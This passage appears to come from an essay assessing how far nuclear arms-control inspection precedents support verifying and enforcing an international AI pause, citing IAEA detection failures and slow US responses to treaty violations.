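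The link between what inspectors measure and what governments fear is also looser for AI than for nuclear weapons. A given amount of plutonium makes a fairly predictable number of bombs, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge in their later study that inspectors could prove a model stayed below a computing limit without showing that the limit had prevented the danger.

Baker's favourable account of the nuclear record needs some caution, because the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures but also faced very few known attempts at serious cheating. The weaker system for countries without nuclear weapons failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. That record is more relevant to AI, because those countries had promised to have no nuclear weapons, and an AI pause would also set a limit of zero. Even the stronger system is slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported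 that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under that system had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A precedent for each difficulty doesn't show that one agreement could overcome them all. An AI pause would face the secrecy concerns of missile inspections, the commercial disputes of civil nuclear power and the problem of hidden sites under a complete ban, all together. Much of Baker's optimism also depends on technology that did not exist in 2023, though the later study relies less on the chips themselves.

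Waiting until a weak verification system fails before strengthening it may be too dangerous for AI. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb before governments improved inspections, but it did not succeed, so they had time to learn from the mistake. If a secret AI project could produce a system that nobody could control, governments might have no chance to improve verification after the first serious failure.

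Finally, detection helps only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States did act quickly in 2002, when it stopped the oil deliveries to North Korea within weeks of its accusation. But after publicly accusing Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, it took five years to leave. A response that slow would come far too late in Gan's model of an AI pause.
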